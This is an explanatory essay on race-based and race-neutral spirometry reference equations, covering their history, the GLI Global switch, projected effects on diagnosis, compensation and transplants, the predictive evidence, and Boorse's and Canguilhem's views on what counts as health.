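Spirometry mainly measures the total amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath and the amount that comes out in the first second. Doctors compare each measurement with the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and traditionally regard 80% to 120% of that value as normal.

In the United States, laboratories also took race into account. The older method multiplied the expected value by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients (Ekström and Mannino, 2022, *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*). Some adjustments for Black patients were as large as 15%.

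Suppose doctors expect a white man of a certain age and height to blow out 4.0 liters. A Black man of the same age and height blows out 2.9 liters, or 72.5% of the expected value, which looks impaired. But if the laboratory first lowers the expected value for Black men by 15%, to 3.4 liters, his result is 85% of it, which looks normal. Software at Boston Medical Center made this kind of adjustment automatically, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated*.

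*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* reports that studies have found lung function to be 12% to 15% lower on average in Black people than in white people of the same age, sex and height. The cause is disputed. Adjusting for race prevents false alarms if healthy lungs differ in size between the groups, but it hides damage if poverty, pollution or dangerous work has lowered the average. The averages would look the same in either case, so they can't show which explanation is right.

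Both explanations may be partly true. According to *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*, genetic ancestry and the environment both contribute to differences in lung function between populations, but race is not a substitute for ancestry.

*Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential early study in which Rossiter and Weill tested 244 men in 1974 who had worked with asbestos but had no symptoms. The healthy Black men had lower average lung function than the healthy white men, and Rossiter and Weill emphasized biological explanations such as chest size. They accepted that social or economic factors might have contributed but suggested these might be unimportant because researchers had found the difference so consistently. This argument is weak because Black people had also been consistently poorer than white people,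 so a social cause could produce an equally consistent difference.

The study also found no evidence that Black and white men needed different breathing capacities to exercise at the same level. This suggests that breathing capacity in liters, unadjusted for race, was the better guide to whether a man could do a job. Even so, in 1984 the American Medical Association (AMA) added an adjustment for Black people to its guide for rating impairment. The American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, recommended one in 1986.

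These standards affected who could claim compensation. In the 1990s, Black workers at an Owens Corning asbestos plant tried to join a lawsuit in Baltimore over damage to their lungs. The company's lawyers cited the two organizations' guidelines to argue that the workers didn't meet the criteria for impairment in Black people. The judge rejected the argument in 1999, but the medical guidelines didn't change until more than two decades later.

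### The race-neutral equations

In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative replaced the fixed percentages with separate equations for four groups, which it called Caucasian, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian. The expected values for African Americans and Southeast Asians were still 10% to 15% lower than those for white people.

Ten years later the GLI introduced a single equation, GLI Global, that uses only age, sex and height. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023) explains that it is based on the same 74,187 people and statistical methods as the earlier equations, but gives more weight to people from groups with few members in the sample. *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* reports that the sample was 77.4% white and 4.8% African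 American. If the weights made all four groups count equally, each African American would count about 16 times as much as each white person.

So GLI Global is roughly an average of the old standards. It is race-neutral in the sense that a laboratory doesn't need to know a patient's race to use it, but it isn't based on a new and healthier reference group. It raises the expected value for Black patients and lowers it for white patients. Suppose that the new expected value in the earlier example is 3.7 liters, and that a white man of the same age and height blows out 3.1:

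| | Result | With race adjustment | Race-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 2.9 liters | 85% of 3.4 liters, normal | 78% of 3.7 liters, impaired |
| White man | 3.1 liters | 77.5% of 4.0 liters, impaired | 84% of 3.7 liters, normal |

The old standard classified the lungs of the man who exhaled less air as normal and those of the man who exhaled more as abnormal. The new standard reverses these classifications, but it can also classify a white man's result as normal when it might be a sign of disease.

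The American Thoracic Society recommended GLI Global in 2023. A panel it had convened two years earlier did not reach a consensus at first, partly because some members worried that a change might harm patients. According to the society's *ATS Publishes Official Statement on Race, Ethnicity and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, five new research articles then provided strong evidence for dropping race. The old practice of using race may contribute to health disparities by "norming differences in pulmonary function", according to the abstract of the statement, *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*.

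### Who gains and who loses

James Diao and colleagues estimated the effects of the switch in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024. They applied both sets of equations to spirometry results from a national health survey and scaled the changes up to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could take the test properly. About 12.5 million of them might gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. The net changes for Black and white people included:

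| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment without signs of blocked airflow | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe impairment rating, among workers exposed to dust or fumes | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Too impaired to qualify as a firefighter, among the same workers | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
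| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

A lower lung function score may bring a Black veteran more disability pay and earlier treatment but also disqualify him from working as a firefighter. A higher score may make a white worker eligible for that job but reduce his compensation for damaged lungs.

Bonner and colleagues found in 2023 that surgeons who saw race-neutral lung function results were less likely to recommend surgery to remove lung cancer from Black patients. This could deny some patients a cure but protect others from an operation riskier than their doctors had realized.

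The effect on lung transplants would have been small. Diao and colleagues recalculated the 2020 waiting list and found that Black and Asian candidates would have moved up about 21 places on average, with an expected wait about four days shorter. Hispanic and white candidates would have moved down about four places and waited one day longer. Since 2023, a new system has ranked candidates without using spirometry.

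These numbers are projections of what would happen if everyone took the test and every institution switched. Most of the people in the firefighter estimate will never apply for the job, and doctors don't diagnose lung disease from spirometry alone. The Department of Veterans Affairs questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024).

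### Which equation predicts better?

If a Black patient and a white patient of the same age, sex and height both blow out 2.9 liters, the adjustment implies that the Black patient is healthier. The Black patient should, for example, be less breathless and less likely to die of lung disease. Researchers can test this by comparing how well equations with and without the adjustment predict such outcomes.

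The results give little support to adjusting for race. Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023) found in *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea and Quantitative Chest* that the adjustment didn't improve models of breathlessness or of abnormalities on chest scans. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, a 2025 single-center study, followed patients whose category changed under the race-neutral equation and found that their later lung function resembled that of other patients in their new category.

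The American Medical Association's *Switch to race-neutral test fixes missed asthma among Black kids* describes another study, in which the race-specific equation failed to detect reduced lung function in 55% of Black children with asthma in one group and 41% in another. Calling this a failure assumes that the race-neutral standard is correct, and children with asthma can have normal results between attacks. But these children had a lung disease, so low scores by the race-neutral standard are at least more plausible than they would be in healthy children.

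It is less certain whether the race-neutral equation is better. Nirav Bhakta, who co-chaired the American Thoracic Society's panel, said that recent evidence showed it was better for judging a patient's prognosis. Diao and colleagues found the two equations about equally accurate. They measured accuracy with the C statistic, the chance that a person who has some outcome, such as an early death, had a lower score than a person who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For death from any cause within ten years, both equations scored 0.620. The race-neutral equation was slightly better for a hospital stay in the past year (0.584 against 0.573) and slightly worse for death within 45 days on the transplant list (0.564 against 0.573).

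The C statistic is not very sensitive to this kind of change because it depends only on how people rank against each other, and the switch mostly moves whole racial groups up or down. Diao and colleagues took their data on new cases of asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the UK Biobank, whose participants are 95% white. Changing the equation hardly alters the ranking in that group, so the two scores were almost bound to be close. The difference is easier to see at a fixed cutoff, where the race-neutral equation flagged more Black people who had health problems but also more who didn't. For white and Hispanic people, it flagged fewer of both.

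Predicting deaths has another weakness as a test. The race-neutral equation gives Black people lower scores as a group. If Black people die earlier for reasons unrelated to their lungs, such as poorer treatment for heart disease, the lower scores will seem to predict those deaths. Breathlessness and chest scans are better tests because they are more closely related to the lungs. Overall, the evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that doctors need the race adjustment for accurate predictions, but it doesn't show that every new finding of impairment reflects real disease.

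### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Rules on work and disability have changed more slowly than medical advice. In July 2024, the AMA's editorial panel voted to recommend race-neutral equations in its guide, which most American states use for workers' compensation. When Khazanchi and colleagues wrote their article a year later, the change had not appeared in the guide. They also reported that three federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, still required race-based equations in some programs. But since May 2025, federal rules have required health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools.

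Khazanchi and colleagues, three of whom had proposed the change to the AMA panel, want doctors and agencies to encourage patients with unfairly low impairment ratings to seek new ones. Kidney transplants provide a precedent. After dropping a race adjustment for kidney function, the national transplant network required hospitals to give Black patients credit for the waiting time they had lost because of it. Khazanchi and colleagues acknowledge that some workers will lose compensation, and suggest accepting the old equations for a limited time to soften the change. This would help those workers but delay the correction for Black workers whose ratings are too low.

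It is hard to tell how many laboratories have switched. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, surveyed American lung specialists but received only 66 responses, nearly all from people at academic institutions. There is clearer evidence of a wider trend. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that take a patient's race into account. Medical societies have also removed race from some standard formulas for kidney function, heart disease risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a cesarean.

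In September 2026 an international group of 27 experts published a list of ten facts that laboratories should record with every spirometry test. They include age, height, smoking and any lung disease, but not ethnicity. Judith Garcia-Aymerich, who presented the list, said in Europa Press' *Un consenso internacional fija los 10 factores que deben registrarse al evaluar* (2026) that the factors left out, such as birth weight and living in a city, may still be relevant but are hard to define and measure consistently worldwide. The group asked researchers to pay more attention to environmental and social causes of differences in lung function. But without a record of such factors, laboratories will struggle to tell an unusual but healthy result from the effect of a bad environment.

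Some specialists now question the use of fixed cutoffs altogether. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, argue that every reference equation has limitations and that doctors should reconsider decisions that depend on a threshold. The 80% rule shows why. In the group with a mean of 4.0 liters and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 5% of healthy people fall below 80% of the mean. In a group of older women with a mean of 2.5 liters and a standard deviation of 0.4, about 11% do. (Both sets of figures are invented, but Khazanchi and colleagues confirm that such cutoffs label a disproportionate number of women and older adults abnormal.)

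### Boorse and Canguilhem on health

Better data could show how much pollution or poverty reduces lung function, but not what it means for lungs to be healthy, a question two philosophers answered in opposing ways.

Christopher Boorse, an American philosopher, has argued since the 1970s that health is a matter of biological fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, Boorse defines the function of a body part as what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in its species. A part is diseased if it works much less well than is typical for the relevant group. Boorse accepts that the exact cutoff is a convention but denies that the rest of the definition depends on anyone's values. The lower limit used in spirometry comes close to applying this definition to the lungs.

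The great advantage of this account is that it lets us use biology to reject diagnoses based on prejudice. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright, who used measurements of lung capacity to defend slavery, claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease called drapetomania. Nothing in their bodies was failing, so by Boorse's definition they weren't ill.

A standard objection is that a disease can be typical. Tooth decay is widespread, and in a town where everyone breathes dust, damaged lungs would be average. Boorse's definition allows for this by also counting a function as diseased if the environment limits it. This is a good answer for the dusty town, but then statistics alone can't identify disease. Someone has to find out what caused the low results and decide which environment to use as the standard, since lungs always work in some kind of air. Race adjustment raises a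 similar problem about the choice of group. A lower average doesn't prove that a racial group is biologically relevant, as Boorse's definition requires.

Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who also trained as a doctor, argued in *The Normal and the Pathological* (1943) that an average can't define health. New Humanist's *What is the meaning of good health* calls the book a "radical intervention" in the philosophy of medicine. In his view, life itself involves standards, because living things are not indifferent to their conditions. An overheated body, for example, sweats to cool down. Healthy people can cope with new conditions and adopt new ways of living, while sick people can manage only within narrower limits. An average partly reflects how people live, including conditions their society could have improved, so it can't be the test of whether they are well.

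For Canguilhem, then, whether the man can climb stairs, do his job and recover from pneumonia matters more than how common a result of 2.9 liters is. Khazanchi and colleagues move in this direction by asking doctors to give more weight to symptoms and to what a particular job requires.

But people can be ill without noticing, and can get used to being ill. A person with early emphysema may still be able to do everything they want. A miner who has been short of breath for years, like everyone he works with, may think this is normal, and if his doctor agrees, they both repeat the mistake behind race adjustment. Canguilhem answered the first problem by saying that doctors know about silent diseases only because earlier patients felt ill. This may be how medicine learned of them, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether a patient without symptoms has one. Disability programs also need a rule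 that treats similar claims alike.

Bhakta has suggested studying how lung function relates to health outcomes that matter to patients, in addition to describing normal lung function statistically. Doctors could then choose cutoffs by the risk of a bad outcome, as they already do for blood pressure. In *Boundaries of Disease*, Boorse argues that high blood pressure and high cholesterol, as doctors now define them, are not true diseases and are at best categories of people whom it makes sense to treat. If lung specialists chose cutoffs this way, they could decide whether to treat the man who blew out 2.9 liters without first deciding whether his lungs were normal.
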